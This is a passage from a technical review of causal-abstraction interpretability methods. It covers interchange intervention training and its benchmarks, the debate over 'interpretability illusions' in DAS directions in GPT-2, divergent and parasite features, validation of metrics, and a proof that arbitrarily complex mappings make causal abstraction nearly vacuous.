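Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\Pi(V)$ is the group of neurons aligned with the variable $V$, and $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output after the swap. In a deeper network, the weights before the swap are used in both the base run and the source run, so they receive two corrections in each step, one through each run.

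### Digits, commands and sentences

The paper compares IIT with two other ways of using the same algorithm. Multi-task training trains the network together with small classifiers that predict the algorithm's intermediate values from the chosen activations. Data augmentation combines parts of existing inputs into new ones, which the algorithm labels.

The first task, MNIST-PVR, uses images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6, and the bottom right for 7 to 9. The training images leave out some digits in each position, such as 4 in the bottom left. The researchers aligned each corner's digit with the matching quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, an image-recognition network.

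| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Test IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| IIT without swaps between corners | 0.1 | 16.9 |

Most of IIT's improvement comes from swaps that move a digit from one corner to another, as the last row shows. For example, a swap could move a 4 from the source's top right to the base's bottom left, so the network had to read a 4 from a corner where no training image has one. When the researchers allowed swaps only between matching corners, IIT was no better than ordinary training. Data augmentation, which pastes image corners into new positions, gets most of the same benefit, so swapping activations instead of pixels added only about three points.

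In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network reads a command about an object in a grid and outputs the moves that reach it. The algorithm extracts the object's size, color and shape, finds the object, and calculates the horizontal and vertical distance to it. The tests use combinations missing from the training data, such as "yellow square" after training on yellow circles and red squares. These are the percentages of move sequences that were entirely correct:

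| Training | New color | New size | New direction | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| IIT | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Interchange intervention training (IIT) helped a lot with new sizes, but multi-task training did slightly better with new colors. The paper's claim that IIT gives the best results in every experiment is true only if IIT combined with multi-task training counts as IIT. Even the combination mostly failed on new directions and longer routes.

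The third task was MQNLI, the set of sentence pairs from the 2021 experiment, again with BERT. The researchers chose the relation between the two verb phrases and aligned it with the activation above the verb in the first sentence. When they aligned it at layer 6 or later, accuracy and IIA both came close to 100%.

Data augmentation also produced perfect answers on MQNLI, but very low IIA. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that correct behavior doesn't imply the intended mechanism. But the researchers measured IIA only at the location they had picked for IIT. Training with augmentation didn't require the network to represent the relation there, so the network may have computed it somewhere else.

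The choice of location also affects whether IIT works. On MNIST-PVR, each quarter of the layer had to be directly above its own corner of the image, and layers closer to the output didn't work. On MQNLI, the first few layers of BERT gave worse results. Researchers therefore have to try several alignments, as they do when searching a trained network, but with IIT they have to retrain the network for each one.

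### Another network in place of the algorithm

*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) used the same loss without specifying an algorithm. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Wu and colleagues made matching swaps in both networks and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output with and without the swap.

The teacher was a 12-layer BERT and the main student had six layers. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the best version scored 77.1, compared with 75.8 for ordinary distillation on the same text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts missing words, fell from 15.7 to 13.5. These gains are modest, and each training step needs extra runs of both networks. Wu and colleagues report that their students keep 97% of the GLUE score of DistilBERT, a standard distilled model, with 97% less training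 data, but ordinary distillation on the reduced data keeps 95%.

Causal distillation works on any text because the teacher network supplies the answer after every swap. This reliance on the teacher also means the method does little for interpretability. Even if the student matches the teacher's internal causes and effects, researchers still have to explain both networks.

### What a zero loss guarantees

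If the IIT loss is zero on every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. No term in the sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. A term is zero only when the network outputs the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap.

In practice, researchers train on a sample of pairs, and the loss never quite reaches zero. The small network still reached an IIA of 100%, because the 0.05 of the second input that remains in its first neuron is too little to change any answer. The guarantee also covers only the variables and combinations of variables that the researchers swap. In all three experiments, the loss was computed from swaps of one variable at a time.

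A larger gap is that IIT never intervenes on the parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an algorithm that computes $3x + 2$ and a network whose output is the sum of three units, which hold $3x$, $x^2$ and $2 - x^2$. Only the first unit is aligned with the algorithm. The network's output is always correct because the squares cancel. If the base is 1 and the source is 4, swapping the first unit gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. But swapping only the second unit gives 3 + 16 + 1 = 20, when the output should stay at 5. The IIT loss is therefore zero even though the network does something that isn't in the algorithm.

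### Networks with a known mechanism

Gupta and colleagues needed to close this gap because they wanted to test circuit-finding methods on trained networks whose circuits were known. Much of mechanistic interpretability consists of looking for circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out a task. Several programs do this automatically, but researchers can't check the results on ordinary language models because nobody knows their true circuits.

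A tool called Tracr builds a transformer without training it, by converting a short program directly into weights, so the circuit is known. But most of the transformer's weights and activations are zero, so a search method that works on it may fail on a normal network. Gupta and colleagues used IIT to train new transformers to follow the Tracr programs, which gives known circuits with more realistic weights.

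Their version, strict IIT, adds a loss for every part $U$ of the network that is not aligned with the algorithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}_\theta, b, s, U)\Big),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Swapping an unaligned part should change nothing. In the network with the squares, the output of 20 would now count as an error, because the correct answer for the base is 5.

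InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way, 85 from Tracr programs and one for completing sentences about Mary and John. For the main 16, training continued until every aligned swap in the validation data gave the algorithm's answer and every unaligned swap left the answer unchanged. In versions the researchers trained with plain IIT, parts outside the circuit often changed the output.

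The project came from outside the Stanford group. The researchers worked at FAR AI, at the University of Buenos Aires and in a training program for AI safety researchers, and AI safety funders supported the work with grants. They wanted a fair test of circuit-finding methods in general, and causal abstraction gave them a way to make one.

On the benchmark, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask by gradient descent. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand had found the two about equal. However, Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. This would handicap methods that rely on gradients, so part of ACDC's lead may come from how they built the benchmark.

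The answer key also has limits. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the supposed circuits affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although researchers widely consider zeroing activations unreliable. The strict loss only requires that the output stay the same when an unaligned part's activations are swapped between task inputs, so the network can still depend on a value there that is constant across those inputs. Each model is also tiny and runs a single algorithm. Because the alignments use whole attention heads and layers, the benchmark can't test whether DAS finds the right subspace, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

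### Uses since 2025

Benchmarks remain the most visible use of this training. For its circuits track, *MIB* trained a strict-IIT model with six layers and vectors of 64 numbers, which took 70 hours on one H100 GPU. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests three search methods on InterpBench's 16 main cases and finds that they mostly fail by missing true connections rather than adding false ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied strict IIT to 30 more programs but kept only the eight networks that passed its check, so the training isn't yet routine even for networks this small. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the training to produce networks of different shapes that all run the same algorithm.

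Researchers have also applied IIT in a few other areas. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. *CAuSE* (2025) trains a system to explain a classifier's decisions, using the IIT loss to make that system follow the classifier's internal process.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a close relative of IIT to language models, mainly ones with 1 and 2 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. After ordinary fine-tuning the reports were accurate, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't match the new one. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information. Including overwritten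 values in the training fixed most of this. The algorithm is trivial here, since the model only has to report whatever value the neuron holds.

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a frontier lab using IIT, or anyone using it on a model with more than a few billion parameters. A lab could have described such work only on its own website, or not published it. But *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, including Geiger, 2026) lists related methods that train on the outputs of intervened models, and none is later than 2024.

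Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without using swaps. Feucht and colleagues had found that the model encodes the numbers in questions about months in repeating patterns, and Todd and colleagues trained it to make those patterns more regular, without training it on the answers. Accuracy on a harder set of months questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. But when they copied the improved patterns into the original model, accuracy reached only 37.3%. Although the training targeted a specific representation, it evidently changed something else that mattered.

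The closest work from a frontier lab is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which studies transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. The researchers mostly train these from scratch, but they also try to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it. They translate activations between the two, switch from one network to the other partway through a run, and train the sparse network until the mixed run gives nearly the same output as the dense model alone. This is closer to causal distillation than to IIT, because nobody specifies an algorithm in advance. They hope people can read the algorithm off the sparse network afterwards. They call these results preliminary, and they haven't managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

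### Where the algorithm comes from

The main obstacle to wider use of IIT is that researchers must already have an algorithm for the behavior they want. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) calls this requirement the crucial difference between IIT and its own approach, in which a network has to discover regularities from the effects of interventions on itself.

IIT is most useful when researchers know how the steps of a task fit together but can't program every step. If they could program every step, they would usually have no need for the network. In MNIST-PVR, the rule for which corner to read is easy to program, but recognizing handwritten digits is not, so the network learns to recognize the digits and the algorithm supplies the rule. The researchers still needed the correct label for every digit to calculate the answer after each swap.

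Researchers can write such a rule for very little of what a large language model does. They could write one for carrying digits, but not for deciding whether an argument is convincing. A partial algorithm is enough in principle, as the single relation in MQNLI shows, but it has to be correct, because IIT will train a network to follow an incorrect one just as readily. IIT also changes the network, so it can't explain how the model reached its answers before the training.

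## Can a successful intervention mislead?

A swap can work through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use and still produce exactly the answer that an algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find directions for which this happens, and called the result an "interpretability illusion". Some of the inventors of DAS published a reply two months later, and researchers are still working on the problem.

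### Two useless directions that make a useful one

Suppose one component of a network has two activations. Later layers ignore the first and add the second to the score for "yes". On ordinary inputs, the first activation is 1 if the input has some property and −1 if it doesn't, while the second is always 0, so the component contributes nothing to the answer. Makelov and colleagues would call the first activation's direction disconnected, because it varies but can't affect the output, and the second's dormant, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary on ordinary inputs.

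Now take a base with activations (−1, 0) and a source with (1, 0), and try four swaps.

| What we copy from the source | Activations after the swap | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | +1 |

The diagonal is the unit vector (0.71, 0.71). The source has a component of 0.71 along it and the base has −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1), to the base. The two inputs differ only in the first activation, but the swap turns part of that difference into a change in the second. DAS looks for whatever direction changes the output as required, so it would choose the diagonal over either axis. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two directions has the strongest effect.

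In a slightly larger example of theirs, the swap even gives the right answer. A network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units, which hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it always holds 0. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the diagonal of the first two units changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value, although the third unit still holds 1. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the direction would have an IIA of 100%.

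### The same effect in GPT-2

Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a matrix to return to the original length. In GPT-2 Small, the lengths are 768 and 3,072, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. It maps the directions in that space to zero, so changes along them can't affect anything downstream.

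Makelov and colleagues looked for such an effect in sentences like the one about Mary and John, where GPT-2 has to give the name that isn't repeated. Kevin Wang and others had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

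The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the name order in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. This should make the model give the repeated name. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed on average.

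| Swap | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, swapping a single direction has a far larger effect than swapping the whole activation that contains it, and most of that effect disappears when the researchers swap only the part of the direction that later layers can read. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. At least one later layer can read any given subspace there, so the researchers counted a part as disconnected if the three main heads that copy the name couldn't read it.

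They also checked the residual-stream direction independently. Without training on the model's answers, they calculated which direction would most strongly shift those heads' attention between the two names. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS had therefore found a genuine variable in the residual stream, though the one it found nearby was doubtful.

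Overfitting doesn't explain the doubtful result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. The restriction to one direction doesn't explain it either. When the researchers used 100 directions in the MLP, the swap flipped 13% of answers, but this fell to 2% when they swapped the disconnected and causal parts separately.

The most informative experiment trained DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real layer's output. This removed even more of the model's preference than patching the direction found in the trained MLP. The effect evidently depends on the MLP's position in the network rather than on what it has learned.

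Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will vary with the signal between those components, even in the null space of the MLP's output matrix. That matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that carries the signal. DAS can form such a direction by combining a null-space direction that varies with the signal and a direction that the output matrix maps onto the signal's direction.

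### Changing facts

They found a stronger effect in factual recall. For 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, they trained a direction so that copying the activation along it from one prompt to another would change the model's answer. For example, copying from a prompt about the Colosseum should make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The swaps often succeeded, but they had no effect without the disconnected part of the direction. Swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

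This helps explain other researchers' earlier finding that ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new route to the answer. That's fine if the goal is only to change the fact, but the edit's success isn't evidence that the layer stored it.

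### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They use the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 doesn't change it. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), therefore has a disconnected part too, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues swap along this remainder and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They conclude that even the obviously correct direction counts as an illusion under the test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

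This calculation works only because they leave the remainder shorter than length 1. They say in a footnote that rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the third unit look even worse, but rescaling actually brings the output to 5, the full effect. The diagonal direction also gives 5 on the rescaled test. The network's output is a single number, so every direction that affects it has the same causal part. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

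Their more general point is that the directions in which activations vary across inputs can have components in the null space. Even a single neuron usually has a disconnected part, so having one isn't a defect. Wu and colleagues add that the small network contains $x$ in two places. If we rotate the hidden layer so that the diagonal becomes an axis, the network still computes the same function, but the diagonal now looks like the natural place to find $x$.

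Makelov and colleagues had conceded this about the small network. But in a transformer, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They think this would make explanations worse, because research has found that different components have different functions.

The other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They add that the percentage of preference removed can mislead. A swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference but makes no meaningful difference. But GPT-2 normally favors the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured on a logarithmic scale, leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a real change even if the answer stays the same. Makelov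 and colleagues argue that several components usually share such a signal, so we shouldn't expect any single one to flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The corresponding algorithm just returns the source's answer, and many directions could produce that result for one pair. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used many training pairs and separate test pairs.

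They also object to plots by Makelov and colleagues in which the two name orders separate more clearly along the disconnected part than along the causal part. These plots show only a correlation, but the swaps in the table support the same conclusion.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 4% in the MLP, and 0% in each of that layer's attention heads individually, including the two that the earlier work had singled out. Those two heads together reached less than 20%, so the name order seems to be spread across many heads.

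The two sides therefore agree on the measurements, and that the name order can be found in the residual stream. They disagree about what to conclude when patching a direction inside a component changes the output but patching the whole component doesn't. The MLP may contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, and DAS may have correctly found one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would work this way. The random-weights experiment supports them, and the reply doesn't discuss it. But anyone judging by IIA would have rejected the direction in GPT-2's MLP, so that result doesn't show that a high IIA in a language model can be spurious.

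### Activations that no input produces

In both small examples, the swap created activations that no ordinary input could produce. The second unit of the three-unit network is 0 for every ordinary input, but the swap set it to 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common this is and when it matters.

Patching individual neurons can also produce unnatural activations, even without learned directions. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the center. The paper proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes.

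The researchers then compared natural and altered activations for three methods: shifting activations by the difference between two class averages, replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS on Alpaca. They measured how far one set of activations would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was greater than the variation the researchers measured among natural activations.

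The unnatural part of an activation can't change the answer if it lies in the null space of everything that follows. The paper calls such divergence harmless for many claims about the overall computation, but not for claims about individual steps within it.

In the harmful cases, the intervention activates a hidden pathway. In one example, a network outputs "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate one of the first two units, and those of class B activate none. Adding the difference between the class averages to a class-B activation changes the output to "A". But for one of the two class-B inputs, this happens only because the intervention activates the third unit, which no natural input does. That output is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A.

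The altered activation can also produce an unnatural output in a different context. The paper extends this network with a third class, C, and an extra value that represents the context. The altered input still gives "A" when the extra value is 0.5, but it gives "C" when the value is 1, where no natural input would give "C". A researcher who tested only the context at 0.5 would miss this.

One remedy is to add a penalty when training DAS. The penalty is the distance between each swapped activation and the average of natural activations that already have the values the swap is supposed to produce. On Alpaca, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on held-out classes. But reducing divergence makes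 hidden pathways less likely without ruling them out, and the penalty also discourages harmless divergence.

### Features that link unrelated directions

A dormant direction can at least be detected, because a swap gives it a value it never normally has. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the direction that changes the output is also active on ordinary inputs.

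They start with an ordinary English model, which chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They then imagine adding one neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Can DAS still find evidence that the new model uses gender to choose the verb?

Suppose a direction for number has the value −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. "The man next to the counter" has the values (−1, −0.5) for gender and number, and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5). Copying the value along the diagonal from the second sentence into the first adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5). The number is now 0.5, the normal value for a plural, so the model continues with "are". The only unnatural value is the 0 for gender, which lies in the null space, so a check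 that ignores divergence there would find nothing wrong.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The alignment connects a direction that separates the inputs to another that steers the output, even though the model doesn't connect them.

Researchers could easily reject the proposed algorithm in this example by first checking whether it matches the model's ordinary answers. If both sentences are about a woman, the swap leaves gender unchanged and the model still outputs "is", but the algorithm outputs "are". This check doesn't help when the algorithm gives the right answers, as many different algorithms for addition do.

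Sutter and colleagues report that, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, DAS finds parasite features in pretrained language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They also found steering directions with no obvious purpose, such as one that adds a constant to the model's sums. If one direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and another added ten to the answer, DAS could combine them into something that behaves like a carry variable, even if the model adds in a completely different way.

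This is a more serious challenge than the 4.2% in GPT-2's MLP, because Sutter and colleagues argue that matching an algorithm under swaps is necessary but not sufficient. Their conclusion depends on judging whether two directions are "causally independent" in the model, which they acknowledge is hard to define. Instead of a full definition, they offer conditions that should generally be sufficient. Without that judgment, someone could defend a parasite feature much as Wu and colleagues defended the diagonal.

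### Testing the measures themselves

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated systems to test measures such as IIA. Each system has an explanation that is generally accepted as correct. Some systems have discrete states, others have continuous ones, and some change over time. They also altered either the system or its explanation so that the two no longer matched. A good measure should accept the original pairs and reject the altered ones.

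They tested more than thirty measures. Some compare only outputs on ordinary inputs, others compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, and others test what information the internal states contain. None of these reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones. Only measures based on interventions did, and only if they also intervened on the parts the explanation leaves out.

IIA doesn't do this. It also compares only the final outputs, so an algorithm could get an intermediate variable wrong and still score 100%. Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error (CAE), which in the notation used earlier for IIA is roughly

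$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathrm{Agg}_{i}\; D\Big(\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big),\; \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the two results on whichever variables the researcher chooses, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the distances over all the sampled interventions. Some of these interventions change parts of the system that have no counterpart in the explanation, and the result should still match the explanation's prediction. Strict IIT adds a similar requirement to training. CAE passed every test in all ten systems, and its value can stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

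These tests used hand-written mappings between each system and its explanation, so they don't show how CAE would cope with a mapping that DAS has learned. The three-unit network suggests that a wrong mapping could pass because two effects cancel. If we claim that the diagonal holds $x$, everything else should be irrelevant to the output. Swapping everything except the diagonal changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, −2, 5), and the output is −4 + 5 = 1, the same as before, so the claim passes. But swapping the third unit alone changes the output to 5, which shows that the diagonal isn't all that matters.

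But the correct claim, that the third unit holds $x$, can fail in the same way, because the parts left out then include the diagonal, and swapping the diagonal also changes the output to 5. The test favors the third unit only if we leave out whole units one at a time. Makelov and Wu disagreed about whether units should be treated as special in this way.

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation works

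*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method that makes intermediate IIA scores easier to interpret by separating the inputs on which an interpretation holds from the rest.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for a variable, with DAS or by swapping whole vectors.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point. Connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
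4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to that group, and see which features it relies on.

The 2021 experiment with BERT also included a search for sets of inputs that could be swapped freely. Li and colleagues use the sets to work out what is missing from the algorithm.

They demonstrate this on GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned to evaluate the formula $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$, where each $o$ says whether two tokens match or differ. The model got 99.7% of the test cases right. They began with an algorithm whose only variable is the final answer. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, and reached an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier token in layer 7.

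The location seems to hold $o_3$ rather than the whole answer, although a score of 0.78 alone could also mean that the model represents the answer there with some noise. The graph shows that swaps worked among inputs for which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, where the answer is the same as $o_3$. If each $o$ is true half the time and the location holds only $o_3$, random pairs should give an IIA of about 0.81, which is close to the observed 0.78.

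Swaps also worked within the other group, but that is less informative. When "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, the answer is always "true", so almost any swap would pass. The failures came from swaps between the two groups.

Li and colleagues then added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the algorithm as a variable. DAS found it almost perfectly at one location and partially at an earlier one. They repeated the procedure at the earlier location, which pointed to $o_1$, and eventually recovered the whole formula. They also applied the method to retrieval from lists and to the city attributes in RAVEL, where nobody knows the right algorithm in advance.

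This usefully answers the complaint that causal abstraction can only test a hypothesis, not improve one. It also creates a new way to mislead, since a researcher could discard the inputs on which an algorithm fails and report a high score on the rest. The classifier in the fourth step guards against this by testing whether the boundary holds for new inputs. Researchers should also report what share of inputs the group covers.

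### Which checks plain patching also needs

Together, these papers recommend checks that go well beyond a high IIA. Some are needed only when researchers learn a direction, while others also apply when they copy a whole activation vector.

| Check | Suggested by | Needed for whole activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on many pairs and test on separate ones | Wu and colleagues | No, because nothing is trained |
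| Compare the direction with its causal part and with the whole component | Makelov and colleagues | No |
| Search the residual stream before individual components | Makelov and colleagues | No |
| Find out which components write and read the direction | Makelov and colleagues | Useful |
| Measure how unnatural the altered activations are | *Addressing divergent representations* | Yes, for the network as a whole |
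| Repeat the swap in other contexts | *Addressing divergent representations* | Yes |
| Intervene on the parts that the explanation leaves out | Méloux and colleagues | Yes |
| Find out which inputs fail | Li and colleagues | Yes |

Copying a whole vector intact from a real run can't separate directions that normally vary together within it. This rules out the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, as well as parasite features within that vector. Swapping single neurons or SAE features is an intermediate case. It can produce unnatural activations, but if researchers fix the directions in advance, there is no search that could select accidental combinations.

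Whole-vector patching can also mislead. The copied vector comes from a real run, but the activations around it come from the base run, and the network may never produce that combination. If two attention heads normally cancel each other out, patching only one of them creates the same kind of mismatch between whole heads. Patching can also miss a component that matters, because other components sometimes take over when a researcher disrupts it.

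Plain patching needs fewer checks partly because it supports a weaker claim. To support the stronger claim that GPT-2's residual stream contains a separate representation of name order, researchers had to isolate a direction and then check that later attention heads read it.

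## Does causal abstraction say anything if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex?

The misleading results so far came from linear mappings, such as the rotations that DAS learns. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping of a layer's activations, including complicated nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, so the definition is nearly empty. A network that adds numbers would count both as adding column by column and as looking up every sum in a table.

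### The five assumptions

1. We can number the possible inputs one by one, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. For each possible answer, every layer has some activations from which the later layers would produce that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
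5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy for a language model to meet. The researchers prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs in a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

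### A mapping that does all the work

The small true-and-true network satisfies all five assumptions. It only rotates its two inputs and adds up the results, and never checks whether they are equal. But someone could claim that it first checks for equality, and then answers "true" if the inputs are equal and the first one is true. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, even though the network doesn't use it.

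The method in the proof gives us a mapping under which the claim passes every test.

1. Number the inputs, so that (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4.
2. Translate the hidden activations for input 1 into new coordinates (1, 1), those for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
3. Assign the first coordinate to the variable "equal". Read 1 and 4 as "equal" and 2 and 3 as "different".
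4. Take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. Their coordinates are (3, 3) and (1, 1), so swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3). No input produces this combination, so we can translate it back into any activations we like. The algorithm predicts "true", because the inputs now count as equal and the base's first input is true. We therefore choose activations that make the network answer "true", such as (2, 2), which give an output of 2 + 2 − 1.8 = 2.2.
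5. Do the same for the other eleven mixed combinations, with different activations each time so that the translation stays reversible.

The IIA is now 100% because we worked out the algorithm's output for every swap and wrote it into the mapping. The network contributes only the ability to output "true" or "false".

The full proof does this layer by layer, with real numbers as the labels. There are always enough labels because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many inputs. There are also always enough activations, since a small enough change to the activations doesn't alter a clear answer.

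No rotation could pass the test in step 4. The base's output is −0.52, and swapping along any single direction from that source raises it by at most 0.07, so the output still means "false". Swapping both coordinates gives the source's answer, which is also "false".

### What the researchers could train

The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The researchers describe the mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. To see what happens in practice, they trained three kinds of mapping. The simplest uses whole neurons. The second is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The third is a reversible neural network, or RevNet, which can apply a complicated nonlinear transformation to the activations and then undo it exactly.

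They first repeated the DAS experiment with two pairs of objects. With an orthogonal matrix, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The drop had suggested where the network combines the two comparisons, but it disappears when the mapping is flexible enough. The most complex mappings also achieved IIA above 80% on networks with random weights.

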